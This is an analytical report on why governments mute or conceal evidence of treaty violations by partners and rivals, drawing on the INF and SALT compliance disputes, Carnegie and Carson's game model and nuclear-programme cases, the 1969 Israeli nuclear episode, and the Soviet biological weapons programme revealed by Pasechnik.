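# Why governments play down evidence of treaty violations by their partners

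## What playing down a violation means

By 2008, American intelligence had noticed Russian missile activity that looked questionable under the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which Washington and Moscow gave up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, officials began to mention the problem to members of Congress in late 2011 and raised it with Moscow in 2013. The United States did not publicly accuse Russia until July 2014.

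Playing down a violation, or muting it, means responding to the evidence less openly or less strongly than the evidence alone would warrant. Governments that catch another state breaking an agreement often do this by waiting, complaining in private, describing the violation in milder terms than the facts justify, or keeping the evidence secret. In this report, the government that holds the evidence is the detecting state, and the state under suspicion is its treaty partner. Treaty partners include rivals as well as allies, and many of the best-documented cases come from agreements between enemies.

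### Violations, concerns and material breaches

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the compliance report that the law requires the executive to send Congress every year, sets out the official American terms. A violation is an act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to another state's obligations. Officials record a "compliance concern" when they have reason to suspect a breach but some doubt about the facts or the law remains. However good the intelligence is, there is officially no violation until officials make a finding, so a government that wants to avoid declaring one can leave the question undecided.

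"Material breach" is a narrower term, defined in Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a rule "essential to the accomplishment" of the treaty's purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with more parties, the others may do the same if they agree unanimously. A party acting alone may only suspend the treaty. It may do so in its relations with the violator if the breach specially affects it, or in its relations with all parties if the breach radically changes every party's position.

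A government can lose these rights by staying silent. Under Article 45, a state that knows the facts and carries on as though the treaty were in force may no longer invoke the breach if its conduct amounts to acquiescence. The article has no deadline, and a private protest (a démarche) would presumably help show that the state had not acquiesced. So the law gives a government some reason to complain but little reason to do so publicly. Using the breach to suspend or leave the treaty takes longer, because Article 65 requires the injured state to notify the other parties of what it intends to do and why, and then to wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency.

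How the detecting state learned of a violation also matters. National intelligence, which arms control treaties call "national technical means", belongs to the government that collects it. Joint inspection works under common rules, and more than one party sees the result. The Soviet Union tended to regard inspection ahead of disarmament as spying. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counts 20 American proposals with on-site inspection or something similarly intrusive, against 6 Soviet ones. American enthusiasm also had limits. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. The US-Soviet agreements of the 1970s therefore relied on what each side could see for itself, so one government usually held the evidence alone and could decide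 whether to share it.

### From detection to penalty

Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum with a Defense Department paper attached, describes how the US government handled evidence of possible Soviet violations of two 1972 agreements. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement, which limited launchers for offensive missiles. Analysts compared incoming intelligence with the terms of both. If something looked wrong, a working group from several agencies decided whether there was a real compliance question. Important or disputed cases went to a committee of senior officials, the Verification Panel, and then to the National Security Council or the president. The president alone decided whether to raise a matter with Moscow, and his instructions governed what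 American representatives told the Soviets.

Policy officials, rather than intelligence agencies, decide whether a partner has violated a treaty. Sidney Graybeal, who had handled such complaints for the United States, told senators in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the agencies report what the other side is doing, and policy officials decide whether it is a violation, what to do about it, when and where. Daniel Coats, then the head of US intelligence, described the same division of labour in 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The arrangement makes sense because whether an act breaks a treaty is partly a question of law, but it also leaves the finding to the people who run policy towards the suspected state.

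After a government finds a violation, the next steps are to protest privately, accuse the partner publicly and impose a penalty. In the INF case, Washington began protesting privately in 2013 and made its accusation public in 2014. In December 2017 it announced economic measures against organisations involved in making the missile, and in February 2019 it gave notice of withdrawal, more than ten years after the first suspicious activity.

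Muting can enter at any of these points, and it takes six main forms:

- A government can withhold the finding, or the evidence behind it. The State Department keeps some findings in secret annexes. Its 2014 charge against Russia came with no evidence and no description of the missile, and Washington released the missile's Russian name, 9M729, only in late 2017.
- It can delay, at the stage of assessment, of protest or of public charge.
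- It can keep the circle small. In the 1970s only a few policy-making officials in each agency saw the intelligence on possible Soviet breaches. The Defense Department gave two reasons: the sensitivity of the information, and the "serious policy and diplomatic implications" of a compliance issue. Only the first has to do with protecting intelligence.
- It can protest in private and leave it there.
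- It can choose a milder legal label, such as "concern" for "violation". In 1988 President Reagan's advisers split over whether to call the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk a material breach, although the president opened their meeting by saying that everyone agreed it was a serious violation.
- It can demand an unusually high standard of proof. In 2019 the State Department reported that China had "probably" carried out several "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, and still made no finding of a violation. That may have been ordinary legal care, because "experiments" is a loose word and not every experiment is a nuclear explosion. An unusually high standard is the hardest of the six to prove, since it looks so much like conscientiousness.

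### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created a channel for private protest. The ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments set up in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972). Each side appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who were to meet in Geneva at least twice a year, or sooner if either side asked. They were to discuss compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", a phrase that let one side raise a concern without accusing the other of a violation.

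The commission's proceedings were private, and under its regulations it could publish them only if both commissioners consented. Journalists learned little beyond when each session opened and closed and where and when the meetings took place. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, called the commission a "silent service". Several congressional committees did hear of any specific understandings the two sides reached. By September 1979 the commission had completed fifteen sessions. The United States had raised eight issues, the first at a special session in early 1975. Graybeal listed five from the Soviet side, one of which concerned the privacy of the proceedings.

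The committee's chairman, Frank Church, had understood the privacy rule to mean that nothing could be released without Soviet consent. Graybeal told him that the rule's negotiators had made clear it gave the commissioners no veto over their governments, and that the United States could publish the results, or even the proceedings, if it judged that to be in its interest. By his account, the silence around the commission was a policy that Washington could have changed.

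Buchheim and Graybeal both thought privacy was a good policy. Buchheim said it allowed candid exchanges, and Graybeal argued that it let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders concluded that the agreements were falling apart. Both men had run the institution they were praising, and senators were then considering a second SALT treaty that would rely on it. But Graybeal objected to delay, which is another form of muting. He wanted the government to raise a question as soon as it had its facts straight, since waiting could encourage the Soviets to test American will.

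### Telling muting from doubt

Silence alone is weak evidence that a government is playing down a violation, because a government that is unsure also keeps quiet. A researcher has to show what the government believed at the time, what it said, and a motive for the difference other than doubt about the evidence. The clearest cases are those in which officials' private assessment was stronger than their public one. Without a record of what officials believed, a researcher can easily assume they already knew what only became known later. If no other motive is found, caution remains the simpler explanation.

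One early SALT dispute fails this test, though it looks like muting. In 1973 the United States found the Soviets building extra silos of a new design at their missile bases. If the silos were for intercontinental missiles, they violated the Interim Agreement. President Nixon raised the issue with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, when Brezhnev visited Washington that June. The Soviets answered that the silos were launch-control facilities, from which crews command the missiles. Some in Washington had guessed this, but nobody could confirm it. As construction continued and more intelligence came in, American analysts concluded that the Soviets were probably telling the truth. They still worried that the silos could be converted to launch missiles, since the same pattern across the whole Soviet force would yield about 150 potential launchers. President Ford had the issue raised in the commission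 in early 1975, and Washington closed the matter in early 1977.

To an outsider, this looks like four years of private complaints about a possible breach of a central limit, with no public charge at the end. In the internal account, the public position (ambiguities but no violation) was close to what officials believed. That account needs some caution because the Defense Department wrote its paper as part of a reply to a senator's questions about Soviet compliance, and President Ford noted that it "may answer responsible critics".

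The INF case is harder to judge. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher if it did not intend to base the missile on land. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible on its own, and analysts could see the violation only by putting the two together. Officials were probably genuinely unsure for some of the six years before the public charge, but the published dates do not show for how long.

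A recent accusation against China leaves even more questions unanswered. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, announced that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that this was the first direct American charge that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it is not in force. The State Department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention any such test, and it is unclear when officials reached their conclusion, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

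Officials may have known for years and kept quiet, or analysts may have become confident only recently. Officials may also have had a motive for speaking out. Hansler and Atwood, in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, point out that the accusation came a day after the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty lapsed, and President Trump had already called for the United States to resume testing. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a pretext for resuming tests. Outside monitors could not settle whether China had conducted a test. The test ban organisation's sensors had registered two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tons of TNT at which its network can detect a nuclear test. The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute a test.

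Internal records can separate such explanations, but they are often released only years later, so the strongest evidence about muting tends to be old. For instance, the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record the argument over the Krasnoyarsk label, with each adviser's assessment of the radar alongside his reasons for or against using the term. Even released records have gaps. Censors still withhold several lines of those minutes, and the executive branch cut passages from the 1979 Senate hearing before the committee published it.

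Most of the dispute about muting is over why governments do it and whether their reasons are good. One view is that silence can protect a treaty, because a public charge may wreck an agreement whose benefits still outweigh the harm from the violation. Another is that private pressure works better than public accusation, since a government can back down more easily when nobody is watching. A third defence is that a government often cannot show its evidence without losing the source, a worry that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird raised in his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* while the commission still had no American members. Critics suspect that leaders hide violations to protect their own policies, above all their decision to make the agreement. A more psychological explanation is that governments misjudge evidence they do not want to believe. This complicates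 the test above, because officials who have talked themselves into doubt are sincere. Some hold that silence encourages more cheating whatever its motive, a fear that lay behind the American strategist Fred Iklé's question in 1961 about what follows detection.

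## The view that silence can protect a treaty

Most scholars of international institutions think publicity strengthens rules. Exposure lets other states punish a cheat, and a state that hears of no cheating can trust that its partners are complying. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Carnegie and Carson accept that publicity often helps and try to work out when it doesn't. They describe a government that hides another state's violation because it supports the rule and expects the news to make other states break it too. Protecting the agreement is probably the most respectable reason for playing down a violation.

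### How news of one violation can cause another

A reactive violation is a breach that one state commits because it has learned of another state's breach. Carnegie and Carson describe two mechanisms that can cause one, which they call pessimism and threat.

Publicizing violations can make states pessimistic about how widely others comply. States comply partly to protect their reputations, and they expect less disapproval for cheating if they think it is common. A state that learns of widespread cheating may conclude that other governments care less about the rule than it had supposed, and that breaking it would do little harm to its reputation. The idea comes from sociology, where Wilbert Moore and Melvin Tumin argued in 1949 that a system of norms may suffer more from people knowing about violations than from the violations themselves. Later researchers, working on subjects as different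 as juvenile gangs and tax compliance, found that people underestimate how often others break a rule when the offences are hard to see, and so feel more pressure to keep it. The effect should be strongest while a rule is young, whereas states that already assume everyone cheats would learn nothing new from publicity.

A government that learns its rival is building a banned weapon may feel threatened and want the same weapon for its own defence, however much it values the treaty. This kind of threat arises wherever one state's cheating harms another, as in arms control, ceasefires and trade. It matters much less in human rights agreements, because a government that abuses its own citizens usually poses little danger to its neighbours. A violation mainly threatens the violator's neighbours and enemies, but it can cause pessimism on the other side of the world.

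### The enforcer's choice

Carnegie and Carson model this as a game with three players: an enforcer that monitors the rule and wants states to keep it, a potential violator, and a third state. Chance first determines whether the potential violator would gain a little from cheating (with probability p) or a lot. That state then decides whether to cheat, and only the enforcer sees what it does. If it cheats, chance determines whether the enforcer can punish it heavily (with probability q) or only lightly. The enforcer then reveals the violation or hides it. An exposed violator can return to compliance and avoid punishment, or keep cheating and be punished. Finally, the third state decides whether to cheat too, knowing only what the enforcer has revealed.

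The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and it is slightly worse off if it hides evidence of a violation. It cannot invent a violation, because it has to support any accusation with evidence.

The third state's reasoning decides whether silence is any use. Suppose it places a value of ω on each state that complies, itself included. It gains b from cheating, and a further d in security if the other state has cheated too, because it can then match that state's weapons. If it knows the other state has complied, it compares 2ω with ω + b, and complies when ω is greater than b. If it knows the other state has cheated, it compares ω with b + d, and cheats when b + d is greater than ω. The enforcer's dilemma arises when both conditions hold:

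b < ω < b + d

A third state in this position keeps the rule if it is sure the other state has kept it, and breaks the rule if it is sure the other state has broken it.

When the enforcer says nothing, the third state can be sure of neither. Perhaps the other state had little to gain and complied, which has probability p. Or perhaps it had a lot to gain and cheated, and the enforcer was too weak to reverse this and hid it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The third state complies when

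p(ω − b) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(ω − b − d) > 0

The first term is positive and the second negative, so silence works only on a third state that thinks innocence is reasonably likely.

The enforcer should therefore hide a violation if the violator will not reverse it and publicity would provoke a third state into a violation that silence would prevent. Otherwise it should publicise the violation. If pressure can make the violator back down, exposure restores compliance and leaves the third state with nothing to react to. If the third state would not react anyway, hiding the violation has drawbacks but no benefit.

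Carnegie and Carson's mathematical model supports the threat mechanism better than the pessimism mechanism. The model assumes that each additional complying state is worth the same amount, ω, however many others comply. A violation therefore does not change the third state's own reward for complying, and it can affect that state's decision only through d, the security term. The pessimism mechanism works only if the reward shrinks as cheating spreads. A different formula could include this effect, but in the published game the pessimism mechanism rests on the verbal argument.

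The game also has no separate term for the chance that the secret gets out. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how much that matters. Suppose the violator will not reverse. The enforcer values the third state's compliance at 10, and hiding the violation costs 2. The third state cheats with probability 0.6 if it knows of the violation and 0.1 if it does not, so a secret that holds is worth 10 × 0.5, or 5. With probability x the secret leaks, and the enforcer loses that benefit and pays a further 4 for the scandal. Hiding pays when

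10(1 − x)(0.5) > 2 + 4x

When the leak probability x is 0.1, the left side is 4.5 and the right side is 2.4, so the enforcer should hide the violation. When x is 0.5, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 4, so it should publish. The two sides are equal when x is one third. Carnegie and Carson themselves expect social media and unauthorised leaks to make it harder for governments to hide things.

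### Thirteen nuclear programmes

Carnegie and Carson tested the rule by checking whether the United States had followed it after learning of other states' nuclear weapons programmes. They studied secret programmes active after 1967 in states that had not openly tested or announced a weapon. They left out Iran because the case was still open, Yugoslavia because key American documents were still secret, and Syria because Washington had no information advantage over other states. That left thirteen cases, with Iraq counted once before 1990 and once after.

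They coded each case from what American officials believed at the time, using declassified documents where they could. The two variables were whether officials expected the state to give up its programme under pressure, and the risk of reactive violations. That risk combined the regional threat with the fragility of the norm against new nuclear arsenals. They rated the regional threat low if officials expected no other state to respond by seeking nuclear weapons or hosting another power's, medium if officials thought one might, and high if officials expected more than one to. They treated the norm as most fragile from 1968 to 1978, firmer until 1990 and firmest after that. A high score on either part made the whole risk high.

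| Did US officials expect the state to reverse? | Risk of reactive violations | Programmes | US response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Algeria, Libya | Publicised |
| Yes | High | North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Publicised |
| No | Low | Brazil, Argentina | Publicised |
| No | High | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Concealed |

All thirteen cases fit the rule, but "publicised" is used broadly. It includes telling other governments privately and giving newspapers authorised leaks, as well as making official public statements. When the United States found in 1975 that South Korea was moving towards a bomb, it thought it unwise to criticise an ally openly. It quietly consulted the countries that might supply nuclear equipment, leaked its worries to the press and threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid. South Korea suspended talks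 on a plutonium extraction plant in January 1976 and its formal weapons programme that December. The pressure worked, but Washington had muted the evidence in the usual sense of the word, because it said much less in public than it knew.

The table also supports the treaty-protecting part of the rule less than it first appears to. A simpler rule, that Washington hid whatever it could not reverse, correctly predicts eleven of the thirteen cases. The rules give different predictions only for Brazil and Argentina. American officials expected neither country to give in, but publicised both programmes anyway. Carnegie and Carson explain this by arguing that there was little danger of a reaction, because the two neighbours had been talking about nuclear matters since 1967 and neither thought the other meant to build weapons. This is plausible, but they describe the two cases as closely linked,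 so the comparison rests on little more than one observation.

The same pair of cases provides much of the evidence against a rival explanation, that governments hide violations they cannot stop to avoid looking weak. Carnegie and Carson add that Washington often imposed sanctions with little hope of success, and that they found almost no discussion of humiliation in the documents. The exception was the Israeli case, in which officials worried that others would blame the United States for letting Israel build a bomb.

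Other rival explanations fit the cases less well. Washington kept quiet about India and Iraq, neither of which was an ally, so it was not simply protecting its allies. Nor did it hide only the programmes of states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which all but five states were to forgo nuclear weapons. It concealed the programme of Iraq, which belonged to the treaty, and publicised those of Brazil, Argentina and Algeria, which had not signed. Carnegie and Carson concede that the silence about Pakistan is "overdetermined", meaning that more than one motive would explain it. Pakistan mattered to Washington for other reasons, and presidents went on certifying to Congress that it had no bomb. Carnegie and Carson discuss another possible motive, the wish to protect intelligence sources, in separate work.

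The best evidence that officials really thought this way comes from studies they wrote for one another, not for the public. A CIA study of December 1975 advised delaying "successive nuclear debuts" so that states close to a bomb would be reacting to suspicion rather than certainty. An intelligence assessment of 1985 suggested that the norm might become psychologically harder to break the longer nobody openly broke it. Both arguments are versions of the pessimism mechanism.

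### Israel in 1969

Carnegie and Carson discuss Israel at greatest length, and their account can be checked against released documents. Israel was not a party to the NPT, which was not yet in force, but it had made a narrower promise to Washington that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. It repeated this assurance while buying F-4 Phantom jets in November 1968. Its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said he understood "introduce" to mean testing a weapon and making it public. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, replied in writing that physically possessing nuclear weapons would count as introducing them. Under the American interpretation, an Israeli bomb would therefore break the promise, and Washington had reserved the right to cancel the jet sale.

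In April 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret study of the Israeli nuclear program. The agencies' reply is in a declassified file with *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a later memorandum by Under Secretary of State Richardson. The agencies knew that Israel was deploying a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. They also had circumstantial evidence that Israel had obtained the material for a bomb and unconfirmed reports that it had begun building one, but the State Department wanted more proof.

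The agencies thought the Arab states would probably leave the NPT and announce weapons programmes of their own. They expected India, Japan and perhaps Australia to find a new reason not to sign, and small non-aligned countries to watch how firmly Washington responded. The agencies also observed that Israel's programme had so far had little effect on attitudes outside the region, because Israel kept saying that it had no nuclear weapons. That observation may be the strongest support for silence in the file.

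They were less worried that the Arab states would succeed in building a bomb. They thought that would take at least ten years even with major outside help, and they doubted that Egypt could develop even a rudimentary capability in less than fifteen without direct help from a nuclear power. They also did not expect Moscow to hand over weapons. They saw a more immediate danger that Arab governments would become more dependent on the Soviet Union and that a future Arab-Israeli war would be more likely to draw in both superpowers.

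The agencies still concluded that the harm to American interests justified a major effort to stop Israel from producing nuclear weapons, and they did not recommend silence. They disagreed about how hard to push. The Defense Department wanted to threaten Israel's supply of conventional arms, and put the chance of getting assurances without a public confrontation at about 75 per cent. The State Department thought that cutting off conventional arms might drive Israel to build nuclear weapons faster. It preferred to start with persuasion and keep tougher measures in reserve.

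The theory recommends hiding a violation only when the violator will not reverse it, and US officials were still arguing about whether Israel would. Carnegie and Carson code Israel as unlikely to comply, and Kissinger did think it politically impossible for an Israeli prime minister to give up the nuclear option. But the Pentagon's leaders thought pressure had a good chance of halting production, at least for a time. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, warned in July that failing to press Israel would amount to "a conspiracy with Israel" (Burr and Cohen 2014, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*).

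Kissinger made the case for secrecy that same month in his *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969). He wrote that the American interest was in preventing Israel from having nuclear weapons, but that Washington could not control the Israeli programme and might not want to try. Israel might already have the bomb. The one thing Washington might achieve was to persuade Israel to keep it secret. He argued that this would be enough because the international consequences would begin only when the weapons became public knowledge, which he called "almost as dangerous as possession itself."

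Kissinger also listed objections to the policy. It would leave the United States with an "indefensible record", since it would be delivering the jets on condition that Israel did not announce its nuclear weapons, while claiming to oppose their spread. It would also let Israel reveal its arsenal indirectly without breaking any promise. Burr and Cohen found nothing in the file to show whether this memorandum reached Nixon, so it is better evidence of Kissinger's reasoning than of the president's.

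Nixon had meanwhile ruled out using the Phantoms as leverage. Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July and asked for an assurance that Israel would not possess nuclear weapons, but they had no threat to back up the request. On 26 September Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone. Neither country's archives appear to hold a record of what they agreed. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test or declare a weapon and that the White House decided to stop pressing her, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006).

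In October Rabin answered for his government that introducing nuclear weapons meant turning from a non-nuclear-weapon country into a nuclear-weapon one. Richardson told Nixon that this did not directly answer the question. Kissinger saw an advantage in it, because the administration could now say for the record that it had Israel's assurance, which gave it a reason for "standing down". In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the NPT, and the White House later ended the secret annual American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona.

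The story supports Carnegie and Carson in that officials described both mechanisms in secret papers, where they had no audience to impress. The evidence that the mechanisms decided the outcome is weaker. Cancelling the jets would have been politically disastrous at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*, and once Nixon had given up that leverage, Israel's programme really was beyond his reach. A president who wanted to avoid a fight over the jets would have behaved much like one who wanted to save the treaty. There is no record of the meeting with Meir, so nobody can say how much each motive counted.

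Carnegie and Carson write that by 1969 the United States had determined that Israel possessed a weapon, but American documents from that year are less definite. A State Department paper written just before Meir's visit said that Israel "might very well" have a bomb, and some officials still doubted that it had assembled a complete one. Part of the silence in 1969 could therefore have been ordinary caution about uncertain evidence. That can't explain the silence in 1975, when American intelligence was convinced and the State Department still refused to tell a congressman so. Officials there worried that a clear statement, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact".

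In the game, the third state knows only what the enforcer reveals, but in 1969 Israel's rivals already knew a good deal. President Nasser of Egypt had warned of a possible Israeli bomb in 1960, and American analysts believed that the Soviet Union was generally aware of the programme. Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes* quotes their view that Moscow might even "have an incentive not to know", because public exposure would bring Arab demands for expensive help. On this view, silence gave other governments an excuse for doing nothing about what they already suspected. Leaks that would ruin a real secret need not end such an arrangement, but an official admission probably would.

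*The New York Times* reported in July 1970 that American officials assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts. No Arab state left the NPT in response, although Egypt, which had signed in 1968, did not ratify until 1981. Perhaps the lack of official confirmation limited the reaction. Or perhaps the reaction would have been milder than Kissinger feared anyway, since the agencies had already judged that the Arab states could not build a weapon for many years. Carnegie and Carson's test cannot show which explanation is right, because it examines only whether American officials behaved as though silence would protect the norm, and they could have been wrong about that.

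### How far the defence reaches

Carnegie and Carson conclude from their own game that hiding violations does more harm the more often it is done. Once other states know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence reassures them less. The enforcer cannot solve this by promising to reveal everything, because it will still be tempted to hide any violation that it cannot reverse. As a result, states may start to arm against cheating that never happened.

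The earlier example assumed that the third state would cheat with probability 0.1 if it heard nothing. If suspicion raises that probability to 0.4, keeping the secret is worth only 10 × 0.2, or 2, which is no more than what the government gives up by hiding the violation. Hiding it then brings no net gain, even if a leak is impossible. A government that decides each case separately can easily miss this, because the loss of trust affects later cases.

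Iraq may be an example. After the 1991 Gulf War, other governments discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had gone and that Washington had hidden what it knew during the 1980s. States then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, stronger powers. Carnegie and Carson think fear of such concealment was plausibly part of the reason. They suggest that an international body would find it harder to hide a violation because many states take part in its work, but that it would also expose some violations that nobody can reverse.

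The defence is also limited as an account of treaty violations, because four of the five concealed programmes belonged to states that were not parties to the NPT at the time. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa joined only in 1991, after it had given up its weapons. Carnegie and Carson count them because governments had come to treat the ban on new arsenals as universal. That is reasonable for a study of norms, but only Iraq was breaking the treaty itself. Members learn much more about whether their partners are keeping their word from news that a member has cheated than from news that an outsider has armed. Publicity should therefore do more damage when the violator is a member, but a failed cover-up should also cause more anger, and one case is too few to show which effect matters more.

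The argument also requires a third state, but many arms control treaties have only two parties. When Washington suspected Moscow of breaking the SALT agreements or the INF Treaty, the United States was itself the state most likely to commit a reactive violation. Carnegie and Carson note in passing that states may play down a rival's cheating to avoid a cycle of retaliation. A president might therefore keep quiet for fear that Congress or the armed forces would demand a matching weapon. Outside observers would find it hard to distinguish this motive from a wish to protect an agreement on which he had staked his reputation.

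A more modest defence of silence is that it gives governments time. In *The Blessings of Secrecy*, the intelligence scholar Rovner (2020) argues that concealing evidence of a nuclear programme may keep a regional arms race from starting while policymakers work out a safer response. He also thinks that openness should be the default in a democracy, and that anyone who wants secrecy must justify it. Silence of this kind ought to have an end date, or at least a plan for how the government will use the time. In the Israeli case, American officials hoped to delay the spread of nuclear weapons by five to ten years. Decades later, as the National Security Archive points out, Washington was still going along with Israel's policy of not acknowledging its arsenal.

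## The view that private pressure works better than public accusation

A government that hides a violation can still complain privately to the violator. Defenders of quiet diplomacy think this is often the best way to stop it. A leader can back down more easily when nobody else knows about the accusation. If he is a reformer who inherited the violation, a private complaint gives his hard-line rivals no foreign insult to exploit. Talks on other subjects can continue, and neither government has to answer a public that wants retaliation.

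Private pressure may also have a legal advantage. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina's argument that a covert act cannot count as evidence of how a state interprets its treaty obligations so long as the state refuses to admit the act. A violator that keeps denying the act therefore leaves the rule unchanged, while one that feels trapped by a public accusation might start claiming that the treaty allows what it is doing.

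### Keeping an enemy's secret in wartime

Carson, who co-wrote the nuclear study, examines the fear of escalation in *Secret Wars* (2018), though in wars rather than under treaties. The book asks why governments sometimes conceal an enemy's covert military operations. One of his cases is the Korean War. By early 1952, American intelligence agencies had concluded that the United Nations and the Soviet Union were fighting a "de facto air war" over North Korea, according to Winter-Levy. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. Soviet records put the number of enemy aircraft shot down at 1,097, according to the political scientist John Schuessler in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). Moscow hid its involvement, and Washington helped by keeping quiet until it declassified the intelligence about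 fifty years later.

Carson thinks both governments feared a wider war and saw two ways they could be drawn into one. Hawks at home might force a leader to retaliate, or each side might misread how far the other meant to go. Silence helps with the first because people cannot demand revenge for an attack they don't know about. It helps with the second because the intervening state can see that its rival knows but has chosen not to tell, which suggests that the rival also wants to keep the war small. Shulsky (2019), in a review of *Secret Wars*, adds that leaders have more room to manoeuvre when the public is not demanding victory. Unlike the wish to protect a treaty from imitators, these motives can arise when only two states are involved.

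Schuessler judges that the theory is right about both the outcome and the reasons behind it in 12 of Carson's 16 interventions. That is good evidence about why leaders kept quiet, but weaker evidence that their silence prevented a larger war. Schuessler also suspects that low stakes are part of the explanation, since the great powers could accept losing these conflicts. Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, points out that a democratic leader who conceals such things may look weak, or seem to be evading democratic checks, if the story leaks. Carson himself sees a moral hazard. He told E-International Relations in *Austin Carson* (2019) that a state has less reason not to intervene if it expects its rivals to keep its secret.

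In the same interview, Carson limited the theory to wars that might plausibly spread, and said that secrecy in peacetime often has other causes. He did think two states might sensibly keep quiet about each other's trade violations, which comes closer to arms control. The bigger gap between his cases and quiet diplomacy is that he explains why a government would keep a rival's secret, but does not try to show that a private complaint will make the rival stop. Evidence for that has to come from a case in which governments complained.

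### Pasechnik's defection

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and, at about the same time, approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including plants that could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. Western governments had been suspicious since an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but knew little about Biopreparat.

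In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected during a business trip to Britain. He told British intelligence about Biopreparat's real purpose and its work on genetically altered germs. One was a strain of plague designed to resist antibiotics, as he later told Urban (1993) in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*. Britain shared the information with the United States.

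President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta on 2 and 3 December and did not mention the subject. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of *The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War, attributes the silence to "political reasons". The Berlin Wall had fallen three weeks before, and the two leaders wanted to press on with cuts in strategic, chemical and conventional weapons. But Bush may simply have been cautious. Debriefing Pasechnik took several months, according to Leitenberg's lecture slides at the University of Maryland, and at the time of the meeting Bush had at most five weeks of one man's testimony.

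On 27 April 1990 a member of the British parliament asked what the government was doing to detect other states' use of biotechnology for offensive weapons. William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, replied that evidence of a breach "would be a serious matter" (Hansard, 1990). The British government had by then been collecting such evidence for six months, and seventeen days later its ambassador in Moscow delivered a formal protest.

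### What else was at stake

The protest came at an awkward time. East and West Germany were about to unite, and Washington wanted the new state in NATO, but Gorbachev had not agreed. Treaties to cut strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces in Europe were still under negotiation. The American ambassador, Jack Matlock, described Gorbachev that May as "less a man in control than an embattled leader", according to the National Security Archive (2020). The Baltic republics were trying to leave the Soviet Union, and Boris Yeltsin was beginning his bid for power.

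A summit in Washington was due at the end of the month. It produced some fifteen agreements, including one on trade and another on destroying 80 per cent of chemical weapons stocks, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

The worry that one quarrel could spoil the other negotiations had some basis. On 8 June Gorbachev told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that Moscow might have to reconsider the whole idea of a treaty on conventional forces if one side acted alone over Germany. The British record of the conversation is Powell's *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin* (1990). Nobody knows whether Gorbachev would have reacted the same way to a public row about germ weapons.

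### The protests and the Soviet replies

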